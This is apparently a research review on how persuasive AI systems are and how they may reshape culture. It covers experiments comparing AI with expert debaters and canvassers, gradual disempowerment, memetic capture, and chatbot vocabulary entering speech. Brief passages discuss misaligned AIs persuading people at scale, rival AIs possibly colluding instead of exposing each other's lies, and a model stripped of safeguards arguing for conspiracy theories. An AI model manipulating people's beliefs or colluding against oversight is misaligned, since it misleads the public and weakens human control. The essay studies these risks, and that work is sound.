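But those defences developed against other humans. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts that Mercier is right about human communication, because a fluent, confident human speaker risks their reputation, has interests that listeners can weigh, and faces consequences over time for misplaced confidence. An AI can produce the same fluency and technical vocabulary whether or not it is correct, so listeners no longer have those reasons to trust these cues.

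People may also resist a machine less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. Few people care much when others exercise, so this difference might disappear in an argument about religion or immigration. But the experiments suggest that some resistance comes from wanting to win the argument, and that a machine may not provoke this resistance. People also evolved to guard more against messages that would leave them worse off than against slow changes in taste, which may alter a culture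 without leaving anyone worse off.

### Rival persuaders

Sceptics also expect rival persuaders to cancel out much of each other's influence, even if all are superintelligent. A study by Costello and colleagues offers some support, because later corrections reversed the effect of the model that had promoted conspiracy theories.

The election experiments don't show that opposing campaigns cancel each other out, although people sometimes read them that way. Kalla and Broockman assigned individual voters at random, and an opposing campaign that didn't know who was in which group could not have answered only the voters who had received the message. Any reply would have reached both groups and left the difference between them intact. Nearly all the primaries and ballot measures in which campaigns did persuade people were also competitive. In Kalla and Broockman's theory, rivals matter mainly because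 they are one source of the arguments voters have already heard when the canvasser arrives. A superintelligence that reached people first, on a question nobody had yet argued about, would not face that obstacle.

Rival AIs also wouldn't necessarily expose each other's lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says it is unclear how well debate between AIs works even when they aren't colluding. It adds that people have a poor record of abandoning a belief when all the trusted and intelligent people around them hold it.

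Competition between persuaders could also transform a society without changing its average opinion. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that people who fear manipulation by a rival's AI would try to ensure that they and their children saw only material that fitted their own ideology, which in an extreme case would produce completely isolated camps. If two equally good persuaders each control what half of a population sees, and they move their halves 20 points in opposite directions on a 0–100 scale, the average stays the same, but two groups that used to agree are now 40 points apart. Competition is therefore a better reason to doubt that one AI will impose its views on everybody than to doubt that AI persuasion will change how people live together.

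### Limits that more intelligence could and could not lift

A formal model helps to separate them. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats persuasion as a choice of which facts to present. A listener has beliefs that a probability function π describes, and a persuader who has a set of facts wants her to believe a claim E with at least probability p. The task is to find a selection R from those facts for which

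π(E | R) ≥ p

that is, for which her probability for E, once she has learned the facts in R, reaches the threshold. Thirty facts allow more than a billion selections, and a fact that helps by itself may do harm next to another. A more intelligent system would search them better than a human could. But if no selection is enough, no persuader can succeed by choosing among those facts, however intelligent it is. It would have to discover new ones, lie, or change the world so that the claim became easier to believe.

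Greater intelligence could reduce several of the limits that sceptics point to. A superintelligence could search for more interesting messages and better ways to target them, and it could overcome some distrust by showing competence at other work. It would still have to wait six months to learn whether a belief had lasted that long, and its intelligence would give it little advantage over equally intelligent rivals.

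A superintelligence would also be limited by how much time people have. An adult who is awake for sixteen hours a day has 112 waking hours a week. A superintelligence could probably get one of those hours for a single cause, but a hundred such causes would take nearly all her time. It might win a larger share by being useful or entertaining, but each extra hour would have to come out of work, family or something else she values. It would need less of her time itself if its ideas spread from person to person without its help, although which ideas will do so may be unpredictable at any level of intelligence. Limited time is therefore a smaller obstacle to changing one belief across a society than to changing most of what its members believe.

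## The view that culture shifts without any campaign of persuasion

Both sides of the argument so far imagine an AI that tries to change what people believe. Other researchers think culture could change a great deal without one. People already use AI systems to draft letters, look things up and talk through their problems. If these systems take over enough of the work of creating ideas, passing them on and choosing between them, they could change what a society believes and does without aiming to. Limits on persuasion would then matter less, because the change wouldn't depend on it.

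In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in ability or a coordinated bid for power. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a superintelligence, though one would presumably make the process faster.

### Why culture has needed its human carriers

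The argument starts from the idea that beliefs and practices compete to be copied. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and currency do. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or forcing people to take part, at those people's expense. Both kinds have always needed humans to carry them. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped useful practices spread, because the communities that had them did well. They think it also limited the damage from harmful practices, because a community badly weakened by one tended to lose out to others, and the practice disappeared with it. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, must keep finding converts or die out.

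Kulveit and colleagues call this a kind of guardrail but accept that it is far from perfect. A custom can make people miserable for centuries if they keep working, raising children and teaching those children the custom. They draw a comparison with natural selection, which doesn't aim at the welfare of animals but has made eating pleasant because well-fed animals leave more offspring.

AI could also let ideas spread without human carriers. Printing presses and video cameras changed how people made and shared culture, but people still had to write the books and read them. AI systems can write, read, summarise and recommend. An idea might then spread because it is easy for AI systems to understand and pass on, or because it benefits them. Its survival would depend less on humans, so harming them would be less of a threat to it. In the extreme case, an ideology hostile to humans could last even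 with too few human believers to sustain it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to bring about this cultural shift by choice. AI offers patience and affection that many people can't easily get from one another, and it produces stories and songs cheaply and to order. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it loses touch with everybody else. Societies slowly learned to distrust spam, but AI could be used to test new variants of an idea faster than societies can learn to resist the bad ones. In the milder outcome, humans would be in a position like that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have used modern tools to produce more elaborate art and stay in closer touch, but remain marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, humans could neither follow the culture around them nor benefit from it.

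The weakest step is the one about machines as consumers. When an AI reads a novel to summarise it for someone, that person's interest still determines whether the novel lasts. The guardrail fails only if AI systems control resources and make choices that no longer depend on what humans will watch, buy or vote for. The cultural argument therefore relies heavily on the economic one, in which AI takes over human work and most spending stops reflecting human wants.

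Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney seems easy for machines to reproduce, but humans did much of the spreading, and AI companies now usually modify their products to suppress it.

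Competition between groups might also keep the guardrail in place. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates populations of learners and finds that this competition can favour uses of AI that help culture accumulate, even though easily produced AI output tends to displace slower human experimentation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, people who keep skills that don't depend on AI have slightly fewer children in normal times, but only they reproduce when AI systems fail. If independence reduces a person's offspring by a tenth and a failure strikes one generation in a hundred, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a tenth of its members stay independent. If failures strike only one generation in a thousand, the best share is one in a hundred. So as AI becomes more reliable, fewer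 people could manage without it, and the model assumes that humans' power to restrict AI shrinks in proportion. However, selection over human generations is much slower than AI development, so neither model can show what will happen in the next few decades.

### Machine culture and memetic capture

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the machine culture framework, which Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises its claim that machines now take part in all three processes of cultural evolution by generating variants, transmitting them and selecting among them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. The Go program AlphaGo generated a new variant when it played its unconventional 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol. Chatbots transmit knowledge, and recommender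 systems select what people see. Humans also select among machines, because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers.

A laboratory experiment shows that people can keep using a strategy introduced by machines after the machines are gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had three machine players in the first generation and only humans after that. The machines found a counterintuitive strategy that people rarely discovered for themselves, and later generations of humans kept it. The task was designed so that people could learn the strategy easily and see that it worked. The result is therefore good evidence that people will adopt useful machine inventions, but it doesn't show that they will adopt harmful ones.

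Machine culture could be good or bad for people. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) is named after the bad case, in which AI agents progressively displace the ways communities produce, select, transmit and contest culture. Cultural evolution then no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise what has happened. Sahoo thinks the most profound change is that AI companions, tutors and debating partners would replace the humans with whom people usually work out what they value.

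The last part of the definition is that people can't recognise the change, because culture shapes what they want. People in a captured society would feel that their tastes had changed and would see nothing to resist. This is a reasonable worry, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because contented people might be either well served or captured. Sahoo's own small-scale example, Sydney, doesn't fit the definition, since people noticed it within weeks and companies acted against it. The concept is more useful if failure to notice is a likely symptom of severe capture rather than part of its definition.

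### Chatbots' favourite words in human speech

The best measurements are of vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours of mostly unscripted talk. They first identified the words ChatGPT adds when it edits human writing. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same path before its release in November 2022.

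In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample covering all topics, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. "Delve" later declined, and in the latest months of data it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample, though "meticulous" and "boast" stayed above their estimates. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models also used it less.

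They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

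*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but raises the possibility that chatbots amplify words that were already becoming popular. Yakura and colleagues' results partly answer this, because they found no comparable rise when they repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates.

The words probably became common in AI text by accident. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that models overuse them because of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The raters' tastes seem to have reached podcasters through a chatbot without anyone planning it. The change is still small. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), slightly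 over a thousand words have shifted in scientific papers, and the overall vocabulary is largely the same.

### Opinions picked up from a writing assistant

Effects on opinion matter more than effects on vocabulary. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text biased towards one side. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who didn't.

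In both experiments the AI was told to take a side. Ordinary assistants are not, but they may still change what people write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a language model. Heavy users produced nearly 70% more neutral essays. However, they had chosen to use the model heavily, and people with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

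Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, and had three companies' models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students made small revisions that went in different directions, while the models all made larger changes that moved the essays the same way. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked only to correct the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

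*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would catch such changes. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, then received AI versions to edit until the text reflected their opinions. They changed the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which versions were AI-written thought those versions came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 0–100 scale) and more confidence (by 7.8 points).

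Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI made writing more neutral, while Röttger and colleagues found that it made writers seem more extreme. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's position, which it then stated more forcefully, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues let people ask for whatever they liked, including a whole essay. If so, AI assistance won't push everyone towards one opinion, but it could still affect norms by misleading people about what others think.

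There is much less evidence about values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that interacting with language models shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus, but only temporarily.

### Whether variety is narrowing

In controlled experiments, AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model reduced the variety of argumentative essays. The paper also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found more uniform and less complex writing but no change in core content.

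Convergence across whole communities is harder to show. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed that some versions of this measure mostly track text length. An earlier study by Liu had found that comments by conservatives on Reddit, but not those by liberals, became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained. When they controlled for length, the difference disappeared. An apparent convergence on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had the same cause. Their criticism applies mainly to comparisons in which text length varies, and they accept that Doshi and Hauser's effect is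 real.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated wording from ideas by studying computer code. He compared 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to solve the same data problem. After ChatGPT appeared, entries became more alike in details such as variable names, but he found no evidence that they became more alike in approach. One such detail was the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of entries that set one used 42, a number already popular among programmers as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel.

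Burtch's explanation is that contestants choose the method themselves and leave the rest to the AI. This would also explain the results on writing, where people may supply the opinion and leave the tone to the model. But someone who trusts an AI's judgement may let it choose the method too, especially outside Kaggle, which rewards originality more than most activities do. If a superintelligence were better than people at choosing methods, and perhaps goals, people would have good reason to let it choose both.

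### What people still control

One objection is that AI only makes suggestions. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) treats language as a pool of words and constructions. AI changes what is in the pool, but speakers still choose what to use. To show that variety is shrinking, researchers would need evidence that competing expressions are becoming rarer in human speech. Yakura and colleagues found no such decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids. Jansson adds that people filter new ideas by how well they fit the ones they already have.

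On this view, whoever supplies the options can influence the outcome without overriding anyone's choice. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas it showed them. Most people agree with several considerations on each side of a question, so reminding them of only some of these may change what they write.

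So far, the influences of different models don't seem to cancel out, though critics can also argue that they might. Röttger and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek changed how writers came across in the same direction on nearly every measure, and never in opposite directions. But a lasting change in culture requires consistent influence over time, and "delve" shows that a model's habits can disappear in later versions. The rise that Yakura and colleagues measured also came when a single model dominated the market.

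Earlier media standardised language too, without making everyone agree. Jansson notes that writing stabilised both pronunciation and stories. Some researchers accordingly class language models with print and markets as a cultural technology. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, largely agree, but they also expect AI to affect culture in unprecedented ways. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI can compose its own texts. Print helped to spread the Bible translations that spurred the Reformation, and so contributed to a change in values, but people had written and translated those texts.

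The most serious objection is that a change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in norms. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a regularity, which is a recurring pattern of use, from a norm. Programmers' use of the number 42 is a regularity, since nobody thinks less of a programmer who uses 7. People also have little reason to resist the word "mug", because they give up nothing by using it, but they have much more reason to resist a change in how they raise their children. Yakura and colleagues ask what more consequential habits of thought might also pass from chatbots to people, but they can't answer that question with their data. The writing experiments come closer to answering it because they measure opinions, though mostly on a single occasion.

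### How to tell capture from ordinary change

Cultures change all the time, so researchers first have to show that AI caused a particular change. For example, using corrected measures, Liu and Shu found that two political camps on Reddit became more alike between 2019 and 2022, but stopped converging before ChatGPT existed.

Researchers must then show that the change amounts to capture. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence, which is a weighted average of four measures:

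index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

P is the share of widely consumed culture that humans make, and S is the share of decisions about distribution that they take. R reflects how much humans interact with one another rather than with AI, and D compares the diversity of AI output with that of human culture. The weights add up to one. A falling index would show that people were handing over cultural work to AI, but not that culture had stopped serving them. A country that happily listened to AI-written songs would get a low score, even if its people could go back to human music whenever they liked.

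A better test is whether culture still responds when people object. It did with "delve", since speakers dropped the word and OpenAI's models changed. The results of Röttger and colleagues are more worrying. Most writers didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so changed neither how often they edited its text nor how often they preferred it. The researchers reduced the distortion by training a separate model to score several AI drafts and select among them, but users were then less willing to accept the text. People may simply be accepting some distortion in return for clearer prose. If so, they should switch to an equally clear assistant that doesn't distort their opinions once one is available. If they still object to the distortion but keep spreading it even then, that would be evidence of capture.

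Researchers could also record what people value before AI assistants reach their community, and later show them how their values have changed. People might approve of the changes only because their standards had shifted too, so a comparison with similar communities that adopted AI later would help. The most direct evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be a practice that leaves its human followers worse off and fewer in number, but keeps spreading because machines produce it for other machines. Sydney isn't an example, because it did little harm and people spread it themselves.

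## How far AI already exceeds human persuaders

The three positions first disagree about how much more persuasive a machine could be than the best human persuader, once someone has agreed to talk. Researchers can test this on existing systems, and their findings have changed a good deal since 2024.

At first, AI and people seemed about equally persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages on American political issues, written by 24 language models, on 25,982 people. According to Bocconi University's account of the published version, a single message moved opinions by 5.77 percentage points on average, about as much as a message written by a person. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, apparently because they were more likely to write coherently and stay on the subject. Another tenfold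 increase in size would probably have added less than one point. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI directly with people and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 won 51.2% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters and came sixth of 21.

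*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer lead for AI. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of the answers in a live chat. That answer was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. But Claude's lead of about 13 percentage points on the first question shrank by roughly one point with each further question, and another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead overall. The human persuaders were also ordinary members of an online panel, so beating them doesn't amount to superhuman persuasion.

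### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in four experiments. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included laypeople chosen at random, laypeople who had won a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations. Experts could research their issues and practise beforehand, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses.

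In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their support on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, and a control group talked to an AI about something non-political. Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. In the pooled data, it moved them 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI did in the same experiment.

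The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The table compares each group with unrestricted AI in the same experiment, so the figure for uncoached debaters differs from the pooled one.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
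|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

After a few weeks of training against AI, some of the world's best debaters still did not match it. This coaching seems to have narrowed the gap, but that is uncertain because the coached and uncoached debaters took part in different experiments and so faced different benchmarks.

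### Why AI won

The third row of the table gives the best clue. The researchers delayed the AI's replies and limited their length until both matched the debaters' averages. This took some effort, because the models kept to word limits only loosely. Each day the researchers therefore set a new target from the conversations collected so far:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

The AI's target message length was adjusted during the study so that its overall average would match the coached debaters'. If the debaters averaged 54 words and the AI had averaged 60 in the first half of the planned conversations, its next target would be 48. Under these restrictions, the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters.

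The researchers attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplies. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found about 37 when AI was unrestricted and about 12 when it was held to human length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

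Participants' ratings fit this account. Restricting the AI lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by almost 12 points on a 0–100 scale, but its scores for making people feel understood fell by only about 7. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared eight sets of instructions to AI models. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to use the patient questioning that some canvassers favour, did worse than the simple instruction. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found that models also leaned heavily on logic and numbers in everyday conversations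 where nobody had asked them to persuade, while people answering on the same topics on Reddit more often used negative emotion and personal testimony.

The evidence for the explanation is strong but not conclusive. The restrictions changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. This last possibility matters most for a superintelligence, because it would mean that a system that could predict which argument would work might get the whole effect in a few sentences.

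Information explains much of AI's lead over human experts, but AI can also persuade when it has few facts to offer. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. They did so within 11 days of the shooting, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. Talking to a model still reduced belief in the theories by about 7 points on a 0–100 scale compared with an unrelated conversation, and by 5.6 points compared with a list of the known facts. The model used fewer facts than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions that encouraged reflection, and pointed people to credible sources.

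### Whether reading speed sets a ceiling

If AI's advantage comes from volume, it is limited by how much people can read. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,760 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. An AI could therefore at most double its output in the same time, and only if the other person did nothing but read.

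Extra claims also bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the restricted AI lost 4.2 points, so each doubling was worth about 2.6. A rough formula for the effect of a conversation with n claims is

effect ≈ 13.9 + 2.6 × log₂(n / 37)

With 148 claims, four times the usual number, the formula gives about 19 points. At the same density, those claims would fill some 7,000 words and take half an hour to read. The estimate is rough because the slope comes from a single comparison and tired readers might take in less. The formula suggests that persuasion has no fixed maximum, but that each equal gain requires twice as much extra reading as the one before. An AI could fit the claims into fewer words, but people can absorb only a limited number at a time.

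The same calculation suggests that humans were at an unusual disadvantage. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, counting the time they spent reading and thinking. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. People speak at around 150 words a minute, and a listener can't follow a machine that talks many times faster than that. AI might therefore lose much of its lead in a spoken conversation, unless it also chose its words better. The researchers note that speech also differs from text in other ways, such as rapport, which could help either side.

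### Model size, training and personal information

A superintelligence would differ from today's models in more than speed, so it matters what makes one model more persuasive than another. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models.

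Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion on a 0–100 scale (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, a ten-point gain would require more than a million times as much computation. The trend became unreliable among models whose developers had used their own methods for the final stage of training. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

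One of the training methods the researchers tested was a simple version of the simulated audience that some believers in superhuman persuasion describe. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models with little other training, enough to make a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. For the companies' own models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The result gives little reason to think that picking the best of a dozen similar replies adds much to a model that is already persuasive, though a superintelligence could predict reactions much better and choose from more varied drafts.

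Personal information helped even less. Models received the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions their training also used details such as age and political party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. However, an AI companion or assistant might learn much more about someone over years than a few survey answers reveal.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's views by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed and so had further to move. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in conversations using this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

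### What remains months later

Most studies measure persuasion within minutes of the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* rated their opinions on the policy proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

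These figures partly support both sides. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people, and any effect from a single chat after so long is remarkable. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But only 14% of the effect survived, less than half the share assumed for the invented campaign in the country of ten million adults. The distribution of the remaining 1.9 points also matters, because a few firm converts may persuade others, while a slight shift in everyone may have no visible result.

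Changing one belief may also affect later ones. Two months after the Trump shooting, police arrested a second gunman. Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. But they found no such effect when they repeated the test after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025. People who had discussed his death with the model were as suspicious as others about a later attack on a church, although they scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

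A superintelligence would probably need to raise a subject repeatedly to keep opinions shifted. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move a person by 19 points. The total might be much smaller, since later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

AI has also outdone experts at getting people to act. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. AI persuaded somewhat more people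 to give, and those who gave were more generous. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with AI or canvassers had no detectable effect on what they gave.

The sums were small, and canvassers don't usually raise money by typing. But models have also persuaded people to sign real petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 14,779 British adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

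Surprisingly, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised the signing rate least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

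Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. In their data, opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This makes the experiments on policy opinions a weaker basis for forecasting how people would behave. It also means that the number of claims probably doesn't explain why AI raised more money than the canvassers. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, perhaps because people who have just given money tend to think well of whoever asked.

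Mobilising people may matter as much for culture as persuading them. An AI could make a practice more common by getting people who already support it to act, without changing anyone's opinion. Others would then see more people doing it and might conclude that it had become normal. However, signing a petition takes a minute and requires almost no sacrifice. No experiment has tested whether AI can get people to make changes that take years and can lose them friends, such as raising their children differently or leaving a church.

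The petition experiments also tested the argument from combined talents by letting the model choose freely among all the other strategies during the conversation. This raised signatures by 23.7 percentage points, only 2.5 more than the best single technique. The extra gain was probably this small because either the techniques mostly work on the same people or existing models are poor at choosing among them.

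### Whether truth has an advantage

If people are as good at checking claims as Mercier thinks, an AI should persuade them of true things more easily than false ones. Costello and colleagues tested this most directly, in experiments on conspiracy theories, and found no consistent advantage for the truth. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Restoring the usual safeguards made little difference.

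The largest changes, however, were more often toward the truth. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. The model seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might be partly true, and persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost entirely.

Truth had a much greater advantage in what people were willing to share. In another experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish an opposing one rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by no more than 8.8 points with any of the four models, and even that rise was not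 statistically clear. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, an AI could convince many people of a false idea who then do little to spread it. True ideas would then spread more easily, even where AI is no better at persuading people of them.

The evidence from quizzes is less clear. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. In percentage points, it was slightly better at misleading people, but they had far more right answers to lose than errors to fix. Claude removed about 41% of the errors people would have made and spoiled about 22% of the answers they would have got right.

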